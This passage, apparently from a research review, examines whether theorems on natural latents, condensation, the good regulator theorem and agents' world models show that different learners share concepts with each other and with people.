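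Researchers also have to find the map, and a proof that an easy-to-compute map exists may not give them a feasible way to do so. Cryptographers, for example, use scrambling rules that are easy to reverse with a secret key but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse without it. A more useful theorem would establish how many labelled examples and how much computing time researchers need to learn the map.

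### Agreement on features that people lack

If every network in C relied on the same non-robust features, a theorem could meet the first five requirements with K consisting of those features. Each feature could have its own variable, the networks would use it, and a short calculation could recover it. But the theorem wouldn't show that the networks share any concepts with people.

The phrase "can learn" also needs a limit. A person with unlimited time could carry out almost any computation with pencil and paper, so nearly every feature would count as learnable. A better definition would specify a test, such as whether people can apply the concept to new cases after a given number of worked examples. The chess grandmasters' puzzles were a test of this kind.

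The choice of K also matters. A proof about speed and temperature might not extend to human-made things such as cars, which Lang, Jenner and Chan expect to count as natural abstractions, much as trees do. It would be even weaker evidence about promises or harm, which matter more for alignment.

### Theorems that prove less

A theorem that misses one requirement can still support a narrower or weaker form of the hypothesis:

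| Requirement missing | What the theorem could still support |
|---|---|
| Scope | Universality within one family of models |
| Selection | Agreement among ideal systems, which real training may or may not approach |
| Use | The claim that a monitor can read a concept from many networks, whatever they do with it |
| Individuation | The claim that systems draw on the same body of information |
| Translation | Agreement in the information-theoretic sense only |
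| Human match | Universality among machines, so that findings about one network carry over to others |

The linear autoencoders are a small example of a result without individuation, because training determines which information the runs share but not how they divide it up. Runs that disagreed on distances under plain gradient descent still agreed reliably, from about 4,000 examples upward, on the subspace their features spanned. Shi and colleagues proved that we should expect this agreement as the data grow.

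Someone could also prove discreteness alone, by showing that the variables systems use come from a list of separate options, but not which options a given system picks. Two networks might then have few concepts in common, but researchers could catalogue the options and check each new network against the list. Such a proof would support the sub-claim that the abstractions are roughly discrete, for which Lang, Jenner and Chan found no theorem.

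The weakest useful result would concern only beliefs. A reader who reviewed the post by Lang, Jenner and Chan sketched a conjecture that, under certain assumptions, two agents in the same universe with access to similar information will come to believe similar things. The reviewer thought this would be insufficient for natural abstractions because it would leave open how the agents structure their beliefs.

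Negative theorems would also be useful, because they could show where universality fails. Shi and colleagues proved that two linear autoencoders trained from independent random starts, under an idealised form of plain gradient descent, almost never reach a perfect CKA score. Researchers who want identical distances therefore have to change the training procedure.

### What researchers still have to measure

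A proof shows only what follows from its premises, and some of the premises will be about the physical world. Lang, Jenner and Chan note that it is easy to describe mathematical worlds in which no small summary captures the shared information. The claim that our universe is different is about physics, so researchers have to check it by observation.

The choice of variables is another such premise. Wentworth's definitions are based on information that several parts of a system share, so the result depends on what counts as a part. Lang, Jenner and Chan give the example of two particles on a line that are always on the same side of its midpoint. Their positions share information, because each reveals which side the other particle is on. But we can also describe the pair by its centre of mass and the gap between the particles, and these two variables share no information if they are independent.

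Wentworth replied that physical influences are local, which strongly favours one way of dividing the world into variables. For example, it makes no sense to use variables that blend the states of five widely separated patches of space. One of the review's co-authors was not convinced, because describing many particles by their centre of mass and their positions relative to it seems perfectly reasonable, even though those variables blend the positions of all the particles. A theorem could assume that one set of variables is right, but someone would still have to show that the world and a system's sensors favour it.

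Researchers also have to check whether real training resembles the training in the proof. The autoencoder theorem about plain gradient descent assumes infinitely small steps, whereas engineers use finite ones, often with momentum, which carries part of each step into the next. Shi and colleagues recorded their predictions before testing ordinary networks, and several were wrong. For example, they had expected runs without weight decay to agree unreliably on nearest neighbours, but with 250,000 images all 96 pairs agreed. This shows that a theorem can underestimate agreement in real networks as well as overestimate it, though it doesn't refute the proof, which covers a simpler model.

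The human side of the template has to come from experiments, because a proof cannot establish which concepts people have, how many examples they need to learn a new one, or exactly where a concept's boundaries lie. If people disagree about 5% of the photographs in a set when asked which ones show a dog, it is unclear what an error of 1% would mean for the concept "dog". Such disagreement limits how small ε can usefully be.

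Lang, Jenner and Chan thought that experiments would often be the best way to reduce the remaining uncertainty, and warned against treating the existing theorems as significant evidence for most of the main claims. They were unsure whether two years of theory had brought major tests any closer. Wentworth answered that, for the details he had yet to work out, it is hard to tell whether an experiment measures the right thing.

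## What do the theorems about natural abstractions prove?

Most of the theorems about natural abstractions concern probability distributions, not learners. The earlier ones describe the information that separate parts of a system share. The later ones give conditions under which two good models of the same system must have a variable in common. None of them describes training, so although they suggest what different learners might all learn, they don't prove that this happens.

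The theorems measure information in bits. The entropy H(X) is the average uncertainty about X, which is 1 bit for a fair coin. H(Y | X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains after learning X, which is zero when X determines Y. The mutual information I(X; Y) is how much knowing one reduces the uncertainty about the other.

### What survives along a chain

The Telephone theorem, one of Wentworth's early results, is named after the game in which players whisper a message down a line. Each player hears only the previous one, so the original message X₀ affects the nth player's version Xₙ only through the versions in between. Such a sequence is called a Markov chain. In the physical world, X₀ could be the state of a gear, and X₁, X₂ and so on could be the states of its surroundings at increasing distances.

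Suppose the message consists of two random bits. Every player repeats the first bit correctly but gets the second wrong 10% of the time. The second bit soon fades:

| Players | Chance that the second bit matches the original | Information left about the original second bit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.531 bits |
| 5 | 66% | 0.079 bits |
| 10 | 55% | 0.008 bits |
| 20 | 51% | 0.0001 bits |

The last player therefore knows the first bit and almost nothing else about the original message. In general, for any Markov chain of variables that are discrete or have a probability density, there are functions f₁, f₂, … such that

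P(X₀ | Xₙ) = P(X₀ | fₙ(Xₙ)) for every n,

and fₙ(Xₙ) converges to a limit. Each summary fₙ(Xₙ) keeps everything in Xₙ that helps to predict X₀, and far along the chain the summaries almost stop changing. One can take fₙ(Xₙ) to be the list of probabilities that someone who had seen Xₙ would give to the possible values of X₀. In the example, this list ends up certain about the first bit and evenly split on the second.

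The proof rests on the fact that I(X₀; Xₙ) can never rise along a Markov chain. It can't fall below zero either, so it must level off. Take two players n and m, both far down the line, with m the later one. Since the information has almost stopped falling, Xₙ adds almost nothing about X₀ for someone who knows Xₘ. And since everything Xₘ contains about X₀ came through Xₙ, Xₘ adds nothing for someone who knows Xₙ. So

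P(X₀ | Xₙ) = P(X₀ | Xₙ, Xₘ) ≈ P(X₀ | Xₘ),

which means that the two summaries nearly agree. Lang, Jenner and Chan turned Wentworth's sketch of this argument into a full proof.

Wentworth drew a stronger conclusion, that "all information is either perfectly conserved or completely lost in the long run." If so, only quantities that are exactly equal in two parts of a system can carry information indefinitely. He hoped this would make abstractions easier to compute, because conserved quantities can be sought by solving equations instead of building a table of probabilities. For 20 patches of wood with ten possible states each, that table would need 10²⁰ entries.

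Lang, Jenner and Chan think the theorem is much narrower than this, because it describes only the limit. At any finite distance, the match between two parts may be inexact. Suppose the players' error rate on the second bit starts at 1/4 and halves at each step. The bit then agrees with the original about 64% of the time, however long the line is. Some information about it survives forever, although no player passes it on with certainty.

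The infinite limit may also be the wrong place to look for useful abstractions. A gear's speed matters to someone standing a few feet away, but noise wipes it out long before it could affect anything in another galaxy, so it counts as irrelevant in the limit. Lang, Jenner and Chan would rather know whether abstractions fall into separate scales or change smoothly with distance, a question the theorem doesn't address.

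### Redundancy without a chain

The summary in the Telephone theorem also depends on which chain we follow through the system. Wentworth's next definition, of redundant information, does not use a chain. We start with any collection of variables, then repeatedly pick one at random and replace its value with a fresh sample from its distribution given the current values of the others. The redundant information is whatever we can still infer about the original values after many replacements.

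Let S, A and B be independent fair bits, and let X₁ = (S, A) and X₂ = (S, B). Resampling X₁ given X₂ draws a new A but keeps S, because X₂ also contains S. Resampling X₂ given X₁ draws a new B and keeps S. After many rounds, S is all that remains of the original values, so the pair has 1 bit of redundant information.

This definition has the same problem with limits as the Telephone theorem. Suppose X₂'s copy of S is wrong 10% of the time. Each resampling can then add an error, and eventually no information about the original S remains. The two variables share 0.531 bits, but under this definition none of that information is redundant.

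Wentworth also proposed defining abstractions as minimal latents. A latent variable is an unobserved quantity used in a model to explain observations, such as the bias of a die. A latent is minimal if the observed variables are independent of each other given its value, and any other latent with this property contains all the information about the observations that it does.

An informal argument connects the two definitions. If every variable except Xᵢ is known, Xᵢ has no uncertain variable left to depend on. Conditioning on the other variables therefore makes all the variables independent, and those other variables must contain the minimal latent's information. Resampling Xᵢ preserves that information, and since this is true for every i, the information should be redundant.

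A similar argument suggests that the summaries from the Telephone theorem are redundant too. If the links of a chain are separate groups of variables, resampling one variable changes at most one link, and one can still read the far-off summary from the rest. As of March 2023, neither argument was a proof, and it wasn't even clear in what sense the resampling process converges. The theory then stood as follows:

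| Claim | Status in March 2023 |
|---|---|
| Telephone theorem | Proved |
| Telephone summaries are functions of the redundant information | Sketched |
| Minimal latents are functions of the redundant information | Sketched |
| Generalised Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem | Proved, apart from some technical conditions |
| That theorem applies to redundant information | Wentworth had withdrawn his proof |

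The generalised Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem applies to systems where each variable interacts directly with only a few others. If a short summary contains all of such a system's information about an unknown parameter, most of the variables must follow a simple family of distributions that includes the normal. Wentworth had hoped to use this to represent abstractions efficiently, but he told Lang, Jenner and Chan that he now thought the claim about redundant information had an 80% chance of being false.

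### Two particles and two descriptions

All these definitions depend on the choice of variables, and the example of the two particles shows how large the effect can be. Suppose their centre of mass is equally likely to be at 2 or −2, and the separation between them (the first position minus the second) is independently 2 or −2. There are four equally likely states:

| Centre of mass | Separation | First particle | Second particle |
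|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | −2 | 1 | 3 |
| −2 | 2 | −1 | −3 |
| −2 | −2 | −3 | −1 |

Each particle's position determines the other's, so the two positions share 2 bits, which is all the information in the system. The centre of mass and the separation share no information, so the same system has 2 bits of redundant information in one description and none in the other. Simpler changes to the description can also alter the amount of redundancy. Adding a copy of a variable makes its information redundant, and merging all the variables into one removes all redundancy.

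Physicists use both descriptions of the particles. Wentworth's appeal to the locality of physical influences may rule out many strange choices of variables, but no theorem shows how to extract the right ones from a system. The later results avoid the problem by assuming that the observers already agree on the variables.

### When one model must contain another's variable

Two models can make the same predictions with different latent variables. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) asked when one observer can be sure that the other's latent contains their own. In their setup, Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of two observables, X₁ and X₂, and both models give the same joint distribution over them.

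Wentworth and Lorell's result combines two conditions. A latent Λ is a mediator if the observables X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ. For instance, two sets of rolls of a die of unknown bias are independent given the bias. A latent Λ′ is redundant if each observable alone determines it, as any small patch of a bicycle in a photograph is enough to tell its colour. A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is approximately a natural latent, because any sizeable chunk of the gas gives a good estimate of the temperature, and the detailed states of well-separated chunks are roughly independent given the temperature.

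The first theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant latent. In the exact case, X₁ and X₂ are independent given the mediator Λ, and the redundant latent Λ′ is a function of X₁ and also of X₂. If Λ′ could still vary with Λ fixed, X₁ would reveal something about X₂, and they wouldn't be independent. So Λ′ must have a single value for each value of Λ.

Real latents meet the conditions only approximately. Let m be the mediation error, I(X₁; X₂ | Λ), which is the information the observables still share for someone who knows the mediator. Let r be the redundancy error, the larger of H(Λ′ | X₁) and H(Λ′ | X₂). Wentworth and Lorell prove the approximate theorem with diagrams, but for two observables two inequalities are enough:

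H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | X₁)

I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | X₂)

The first splits the uncertainty about Λ′ into the part that X₁ would remove and the part that would remain. The second holds because X₁ can reveal no more about Λ′ than it reveals about X₂, except for whatever X₂ fails to determine about Λ′. Together they give

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ m + H(Λ′ | X₁) + H(Λ′ | X₂) ≤ m + 2r.

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the bound with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times and records whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias is an exact mediator, so m is zero. Carol's first result is almost redundant, because the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it, nearly all from coins that are close to fair. The theorem implies that knowing the bias leaves at most about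 0.12 bits of uncertainty about her first result. The longer form of the bound gives 0.058 bits, since the first batch determines its own result exactly.

The translation theorem follows. When Alice's and Bob's latents are both mediators, Alice can guarantee that hers is a function of his, whichever mediator he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent. A natural latent is redundant, so Bob's mediator must determine it. For the converse, Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, since anyone who knows X₁ has nothing left to learn about it from X₂. He could also use X₂. Alice's guarantee must cover both choices, so X₁ alone and X₂ alone must each determine her latent, which makes it redundant.

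When the conditions hold only approximately, their errors bound the uncertainty in the conclusion. If Alice's latent has a redundancy error of r and Bob's has a mediation error of m, Bob's latent leaves at most m + 2r bits of uncertainty about Alice's. Conversely, if every exact mediator is guaranteed to leave at most g bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent, its redundancy error is at most g.

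When both observers have natural latents, each latent determines the other, so they contain the same information. But the "only if" half depends on allowing Bob to use a raw observation as his latent, which a learner that had to keep its model small might never do. A natural latent is therefore enough for Alice's guarantee, but a weaker condition may also be enough if she knows more about how Bob learns.

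### A shared bit and a noisy copy

In the example where X₁ = (S, A) and X₂ = (S, B), the shared bit S is an exact natural latent because each observable contains it and A and B are independent. Bob might use S, its opposite, or a larger variable such as (S, A), all of which determine S.

Now let X₂ contain S′, a copy of S that is wrong 10% of the time. Alice uses S, and Bob uses S′. Each of these is an exact mediator, and the two models make identical predictions about X₁ and X₂. But someone who knows S′ is still uncertain about S by

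−0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 = 0.469 bits,

and the same is true in the other direction. Alice's latent has a redundancy error of 0.469 bits, so the theorem allows a disagreement of up to 0.938 bits, and the longer form of the bound gives exactly 0.469. For a latent that has only 1 bit of information in the first place, that is a poor translation.

No exact natural latent exists here, because it would have to be a function of X₁ and also of X₂. The only such function is a constant, which doesn't explain why S and S′ usually match. In general, two observables have an exact natural latent only if some quantity is exactly equal in both and the observables are independent given its value. Wentworth and Lorell expect most interesting natural latents to be approximate.

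More observations can make an approximate latent much better. Suppose each observable contains five separate readings of S instead of one, and each reading is wrong 10% of the time. Either set of five leaves only 0.043 bits of uncertainty about S, so any exact mediator determines S to within 0.086 bits. Wentworth and Lorell recommend this kind of grouping for a die rolled 1,000 times. Treating each roll as a separate observable gives a poor bound, but treating the first 500 rolls and the last 500 as two observables should give a much better one.

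Natural latents do not determine which concepts a system uses. Suppose both observables contain two shared bits, S and R. The pair (S, R) is then a natural latent. But S and a bit that records whether S and R match contain the same information, so a system could use either description. Likewise, if every patch of the gear reveals both speed and temperature, the natural latent contains both, and any reversible mixture of the two is also a natural latent.

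### Condensation and many concepts at once

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, introduced in 2025, divides the shared information into parts. Demski (2025) explains it in *Condensation* using the analogy of an information desk. The clerks keep notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks a set of questions, a clerk fetches every notebook tagged with at least one of them. The aim is to organise the notebooks so that clerks never carry more text than the answers need.

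In the mathematical version, the questions are given variables and the notebooks are latent variables, with at most one latent for each possible set of tags. The latents tagged with a variable must together be enough to reconstruct it. The score for a set of questions is the total entropy of the latents fetched, counting only what each latent adds to those with more tags. The score can't be lower than the entropy of the answers. If the two are equal for every set of questions, the condensation is perfect.

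Kirchner (2026), in *Elementary condensation*, gives a small example with three words. A coin flip picks the topic, animals or tools, and each word is then one of two words from that topic. Two of the words together contain 3 bits of information: one for the topic and one for each choice of word. How much one has to read to find out the first two words depends on where one keeps the topic:

| How one files the topic | Bits read for words 1 and 2 |
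|---|---|
| Inside each word, with no separate entry | 4 |
| As an entry tagged with all three words | 3 |
| As an entry tagged with words 2 and 3, and again inside word 1 | 4 |

Only the second arrangement is perfect. In the others, someone who asks about both words reads the topic twice.

Eisenstat proved that if two condensations of the same variables are both perfect, then for any set of those variables, all the latents whose tags include the whole set, taken together, contain the same information in both condensations. This can separate concepts that natural latents leave together. Suppose S and R both occur in X₁ and X₂, but only S occurs in X₃ and only R occurs in X₄. Up to relabelling, the latent tagged with X₁, X₂ and X₃ is then S, and the one tagged with X₁, X₂ and X₄ is R. Replacing either with a mixture of the two would increase the amount of information needed to answer some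 question.

The separation depends entirely on the tags. If the given variables are patches of a gear that each reveal both its speed and its temperature, the two quantities have the same tags and stay in one latent. Adding readings from a rev counter and a thermometer would separate them. Demski suggests treating the given variables as questions that interest us, not as raw observations. If so, which concepts are separated depends partly on which questions interest us.

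An exact natural latent over several variables gives a simple special case of perfect condensation, in which the natural latent is tagged with all the variables and each variable has one private latent for whatever is left in it. Conversely, the shared latents of any perfect condensation together form a single mediator. This mediator can be recovered from the variables even if any one of them is missing, but usually not from one variable alone, because some of the mediator's parts may be shared by only a few variables.

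Some data have no good condensation. One example is two fair coin tosses and a third variable that records whether they match. Any two of the three variables determine the third, but no two share information. If one stores each variable separately, a question about all three requires reading 3 bits for an answer that contains 2. If one stores only the coin tosses and tags both with the third variable, a question about the match requires reading 2 bits instead of 1.

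Real condensations will be imperfect, and Eisenstat's objectivity theorem (Theorem 6.8 of his 2025 paper) covers these. If someone knows a group of latents in one model, the theorem limits how uncertain they can be about a group in the other. The limit depends on how well one can recover latents from the given variables and on how much dependence between latents the tags leave unexplained. Choosing a slightly larger group in the known model can often reduce the uncertainty, because it includes information that has leaked into latents with similar tags.

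### What researchers added in 2026

In *Research directions in condensation*, Eisenstat (2026) looks for conditions under which this general theorem gives a simple match between concepts. One condition, almost perfect condensation, requires a limited number of latents that are almost independent apart from what they inherit from latents with more tags. It also requires that each latent can be recovered, with little uncertainty, from any sufficiently large group of its tagged variables. If the sets of tags also differ enough from each other, the latents of two such condensations should match one to one. Without that separation, a small group of latents in one model should still determine each latent in the other. Eisenstat describes these consequences informally, without a full statement or proof.

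Eisenstat's example of almost perfect condensation uses many dice of unknown bias. Each observation is the sum of the rolls of two dice, and each die contributes to many observations, so a large enough group of observations reveals its bias. He calls the example artificial and wants more realistic ones.

A random walk, in which each step goes up or down with equal chance, shows why a one-to-one match between latents may be too much to expect. One can summarise the path by recording the position near the middle, then near the middle of each half, and so on. Two people who choose slightly different places to record will both have latents with exactly the right independence, but each of one person's latents will depend closely on a few of the other's rather than on just one. Since one can move a recording point a single step at a time, these latents look more like a continuous family than the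 discrete set that the universality hypothesis predicts. Eisenstat asks whether a match of a few latents to one is the best possible here.

Demski (2026), in *Condensation and relevance*, points out that two observers first have to agree on which given variables exist, such as the readings of certain instruments, though not on all their values. He also discusses a weakness in the version of the theory that measures message length instead of entropy. Suppose a coin lands heads 99.999% of the time. Recording one flip still takes a whole symbol, so knowing the bias doesn't shorten the message, and the theory gives no reason to posit a bias. Grouping many flips into one variable solves this but reintroduces the lumping that condensation is meant to avoid. Demski suggests allowing symbols of different lengths instead, so that a likely outcome adds almost nothing to the message's length.

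To compute condensation scores on real networks, Kirchner ran 50,000 short passages through a small transformer and GPT-2 small. He extracted features from the networks' activity with sparse autoencoders, principal component analysis (which finds the directions of greatest variation) and random directions. He then turned each feature into a yes-or-no variable and tagged it with the word positions it correlated with. On artificial data with seven known shared concepts, the sparse autoencoder came 86% of the way to the best possible score. It also beat the other two methods on the openings of children's stories, though by less. Its top feature there responded to "once upon a time there was a", so it carried information about all the words in the opening at once.

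On another task, principal components clearly outperformed the sparse autoencoder's features. The network read a list of words in which the first word reappeared at the end. The shared concept was the identity of that word, which was one of 50 and so carried 5.6 bits of information. The sparse autoencoder mostly found features for single words, each active on about 2% of the passages, and four such features together carry only about 0.56 bits. The principal components were each active for about 20% of the words, and four of them can carry up to 2.9 bits.

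These results show that the score can rank methods of finding features, and that the ranking depends on the kind of concept in the data. The results also depend on the choice of observed variables. On random windows of web text, no method did noticeably better than storing the words separately, perhaps because word positions are the wrong units for such text. Kirchner says he did not test the agreement theorem. He proposes training two sparse autoencoders from different random seeds and checking whether good scores correlate with agreement. Autoencoders trained on the same network can share as few as 30% of their features, so this would be a demanding test.

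### How the results fare against the six requirements

| Requirement | Telephone theorem | Natural latents | Condensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any Markov chain, but no learners | Any two models that agree on the observables and have mediating latents | Any two models that condense the same variables well |
| Selection | Not addressed | Intuition only | Not addressed |
| Use | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed |
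| Individuation | One summary | One latent for all the shared information | Separates concepts that have different tags |
| Translation | Not addressed | A translation exists, at unknown cost | A translation exists, at unknown cost |
| Human match | Not addressed | Only if people's models meet the conditions | Only if people's models meet the conditions |

Condensation makes progress on individuation, for which Lang, Jenner and Chan found no theorem in 2023. But neither condensation nor the theory of natural latents solves the problem they raised about one-way permutations. Both ignore how much computation is needed to unscramble a latent, so they treat a scrambled latent as equivalent to the original. Wentworth and Lorell say their result makes translation possible in principle, but that observers still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

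The main remaining gap is selection, meaning a proof that learners will represent natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell offer two reasons to expect this, which they present as intuitions, not theorems about learners. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, so a system that predicts some observables from others through a narrow channel might be expected to send only the latent. It is also the largest redundant variable, so a system that must work even if it loses any one input might be expected to track it.

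Suppose a network that predicts X₂ from X₁ passes all the information it uses through a layer with activity Z. If its predictions are as good as X₁ allows, Z is a mediator. If its average loss, in bits, is higher than the minimum by e, the mediation error of Z is at most e. The first theorem then implies that Z determines any natural latent with redundancy error r to within e + 2r bits. For example, if the network's loss is within 0.05 bits of the minimum and the latent's redundancy error is 0.02 bits, Z determines the latent to within 0.09 bits.

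This holds however the network learned, but it assumes low loss and doesn't show that training achieves it. The guarantee about what the layer represents is also weak, because a layer that copied X₁ or scrambled it reversibly would satisfy it. Showing that a learner isolates the natural latent requires the narrow channel as well.

In the bit example, if the channel can carry only one bit, the best message for predicting X₂ = (S, B) from X₁ = (S, A) is S or its opposite, since A is useless. With a two-bit channel, the network could also send A without making its predictions worse. If X₂ contains the noisy copy S′, the best message is S for a network that predicts X₂ from X₁, and S′ for one that predicts X₁ from X₂.

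A channel that is too narrow creates a different problem. Suppose the two observables share both S and R, but the network can send only one bit. Sending S, R, or whether S and R match would each reduce the uncertainty about X₂ by 1 bit. Three networks could therefore predict equally well, each with a different concept, and any one network's message would give no information about either of the others.

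## What do the theorems about capable agents prove?

The theorems about natural latents compare models of the same data, but don't involve an agent that has to act on its model. Other theorems show that an agent that does well enough on enough tasks must have a model of its environment. Capable agents in the same environment should then have similar models, which would strongly support the universality hypothesis, though how strongly depends on each theorem's definition of a model.

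### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, claimed that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible "must be isomorphic with the system being regulated", meaning that the two have the same structure. The paper has more than 1,700 citations, according to *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, but people still dispute whether it proves what its title claims.

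In the paper's set-up, the regulator sees the state of a system and picks a response, and the state and response together determine an outcome. The best regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible, which means giving it the lowest entropy. Suppose a regulator alternates between two responses to the same state, and they lead to different outcomes. Always giving one of them would make the outcome more predictable, so the best regulator never alternates between them. If both responses lead to the same outcome, alternating adds needless complexity, which the simplest regulator avoids. The theorem therefore shows that the simplest of the best regulators always responds to a given state in the same way.

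The "model" is only this rule, which assigns a response to each state and may assign the same response to all of them. For example, if a deep cellar stays at 12°C whatever the weather, leaving the heater on one setting keeps its temperature most predictable. By the theorem's standard, that fixed setting is a model of the weather. Low entropy is also a strange measure of success, since a room always at 40°C is as predictable as one always at 20°C.

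Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, objects that such a definition of an internal model is far too permissive because it covers systems that don't use one. Wentworth was blunter in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), writing that he may never have read a maths paper with a more misleading title and summary.

### Storing information before the task is known

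The original regulator sees the system's state when it acts, so it needs no memory. In Wentworth's repaired version, the regulator first receives data X about the system's state S and stores a memory M. It then loses access to X, learns which task it faces, and must choose a response using only M and the task description. It aims to maximise expected utility, so an outcome has to be good and not merely predictable.

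An optimal regulator can store the same memory for two sets of data only if the same response is best for both in every possible task. If any two sets of data that imply different probabilities for S require different responses in at least one task, the memory must determine those probabilities. If the memory also contains nothing unnecessary, it contains exactly those probabilities, in some encoding.

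Suppose a forecaster studies the evening's weather readings and can keep only a short note. The next morning, someone offers a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, which is worth buying if the chance of rain exceeds its price in pounds. If the price is always 50p, the note only has to record whether the chance is above a half. If the price could be anything up to £1, readings that imply a 60% chance and readings that imply a 65% chance need different notes, because only a 65% chance would justify paying 62p.

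This is much closer to what people usually mean by a model, and a regulator that ignores its data no longer qualifies. The result comes from the variety of future tasks. In a neural network, X could be the training data, M could be the weights, and each new input could set the task. But training tasks may not be varied enough to make every difference in the data matter, and the network would then need to store only the differences that do. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* relaxes another of the original assumptions by allowing chance to affect the outcome even when the state and response are fixed.

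### Agents that adapt when causes change

A forecaster can predict rain from a falling barometer without knowing what causes what, but knowing the causes matters once someone tampers with the barometer. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that keeps doing well after a wide range of such changes must have learned the causes.

A causal Bayesian network represents the environment. It has an arrow from each cause to its effects and a table of probabilities for each variable given its causes. Each variable has finitely many possible values. The agent makes a decision that doesn't affect the environment, such as a prediction, and receives a utility that depends on the decision and the environment. At least one possible change in the environment must change the best decision. The agent must perform well, without retraining, after any "local"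 change, which replaces each value of a variable according to a fixed rule, and after any random mixture of such changes. It knows which change has occurred.

For almost all tasks of this kind, the policies of an optimal agent determine every arrow and probability among the variables that influence its utility. If the agent's expected utility is always within δ of the best possible, one can still recover approximate probabilities P′ that satisfy

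|P′(vᵢ | paᵢ) − P(vᵢ | paᵢ)| ≤ γ(δ),

where vᵢ is a value of one variable and paᵢ the values of its direct causes. The bound γ(δ) is zero when δ is zero and grows in proportion to δ while δ is small. The recovered network may omit weak causal links. The exceptions to "almost all" are finely tuned cases, such as a variable that changes how widely another varies but not its average, and so never alters the best decision.

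The proof finds the mixture of changes at which the agent's decision switches. Suppose an agent predicts whether a machine will overheat, and scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong. It can't see the machine, but knows that someone will block the cooling fan with probability w and will otherwise hold the machine at a safe temperature. If blocking the fan causes overheating 80% of the time, the chance of overheating is 0.8w, so an optimal agent starts to predict overheating when w passes 0.625, where that chance reaches 0.5. An observer who sees this switch can calculate that blocking the fan causes overheating with probability 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. If the agent's expected score can be up to 0.02 below the best, it might switch anywhere between 0.6125 and 0.6375, and the observer's estimate could be anywhere from 0.784 to 0.816.

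Similar questions about an unblocked fan would show whether blocking it makes a difference. A recorded correlation between blocked fans and overheated machines could not establish this by itself, because overheating might cause the blockage. Richens and Everitt also proved a converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find near-optimal decisions after such changes.

They acknowledge that the theorem requires robustness to a very large set of changes, and they expect agents that handle fewer changes to reveal less of the network. They also expect that they can extend the theorem to agents whose decisions affect the environment.

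### Reading a probability from an agent's choices

Agents that act on their environment are the subject of a later theorem by Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*. Here the environment stays the same and the goals vary. The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent can get from any state to any other, at least with luck, and the probabilities don't change over time.
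- The agent sees the full state, and its choices involve no randomness.
- A goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching a certain state, taking a certain action there and landing in another state next. It can also offer a choice between several sequences. Its depth is the number of steps in the longest one.
- For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

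Let P be the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. The agent's policy then determines an estimate P̂ such that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For small δ and large n, the error shrinks faster, on the order of δ/√n + 1/n. This holds for every transition, so the agent's choices are enough to reconstruct an approximate table of how the whole environment behaves.

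To see how the procedure works, suppose a robot gets through a stiff door on 30% of its attempts. An observer sets it a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways. It can press a red button, then try the door 100 times and get through at most k times. Or it can press a blue button, then try the door 100 times and get through more than k times. The first move commits the robot to one of these. Since it can always return to the door and has no time limit, its best chance of success depends only on the door:

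| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Better first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 98% | Blue |
| 25 | 16% | 84% | Blue |
| 29 | 46% | 54% | Blue |
| 30 | 55% | 45% | Red |
| 35 | 88% | 12% | Red |

An optimal robot switches from blue to red at k = 30, and dividing k by 100 gives the door's probability, 0.30. The paper's algorithm first subtracts 0.5 from k, which gives 0.295, while the proof of the general bound uses k/100.

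Each try takes two steps and the button adds one, so 100 tries make a goal of depth 201. For an optimal agent, the printed bound is about 0.046. If δ is 0.2, the bound is 0.051. The robot can then choose the worse option when the two are close, but it still has to switch at 29, 30 or 31. Even with a δ of 0.9, an agent that can handle 1,000 tries has the same bound as an optimal agent with 100. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent that is competent at long enough goals must have accurate information about its environment, even if its success rate is well below the best possible.

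The relative error can still be large for rare events. If the robot's push breaks the door once in 1,000 tries, the most likely number of breakages in 100 tries is zero. A robot that thought the door could never break would make the same choices about breakages, so the observer would estimate the risk as zero.

Agents that pursue only immediate results need no such model. Richens and colleagues proved that one can't infer any limit on the transition probabilities from an agent that is optimal only for goals about the next state. Such an agent has to know which action is most likely to achieve its goal, but not how likely that action is to succeed. If all actions have the same effects, every choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are.

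An experiment tested the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions, using a simpler set of goals. The agents learned from 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour. With 10,000 steps, the average error of the recovered probabilities was 0.066 for goals of depth up to 10 and 0.031 for depth up to 200, and it didn't improve at greater depths. Every agent failed completely at some goals and so broke the theorem's assumption, but the procedure still worked because average performance was good. The agents planned with explicit models, which the procedure couldn't access. The experiment therefore tests whether the procedure can recover an existing model, not whether agents without one would develop it.

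An agent must know more under the 2024 theorem than under this one. If two variables change together at each step, an agent can plan from their joint probabilities without knowing whether one causes the other. It needs to know the causal direction only if someone may interfere with one of them.

### Random choices and hidden states

Richens and colleagues left open what an agent must learn about variables it can't observe. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that can't observe every variable and to agents that choose at random.

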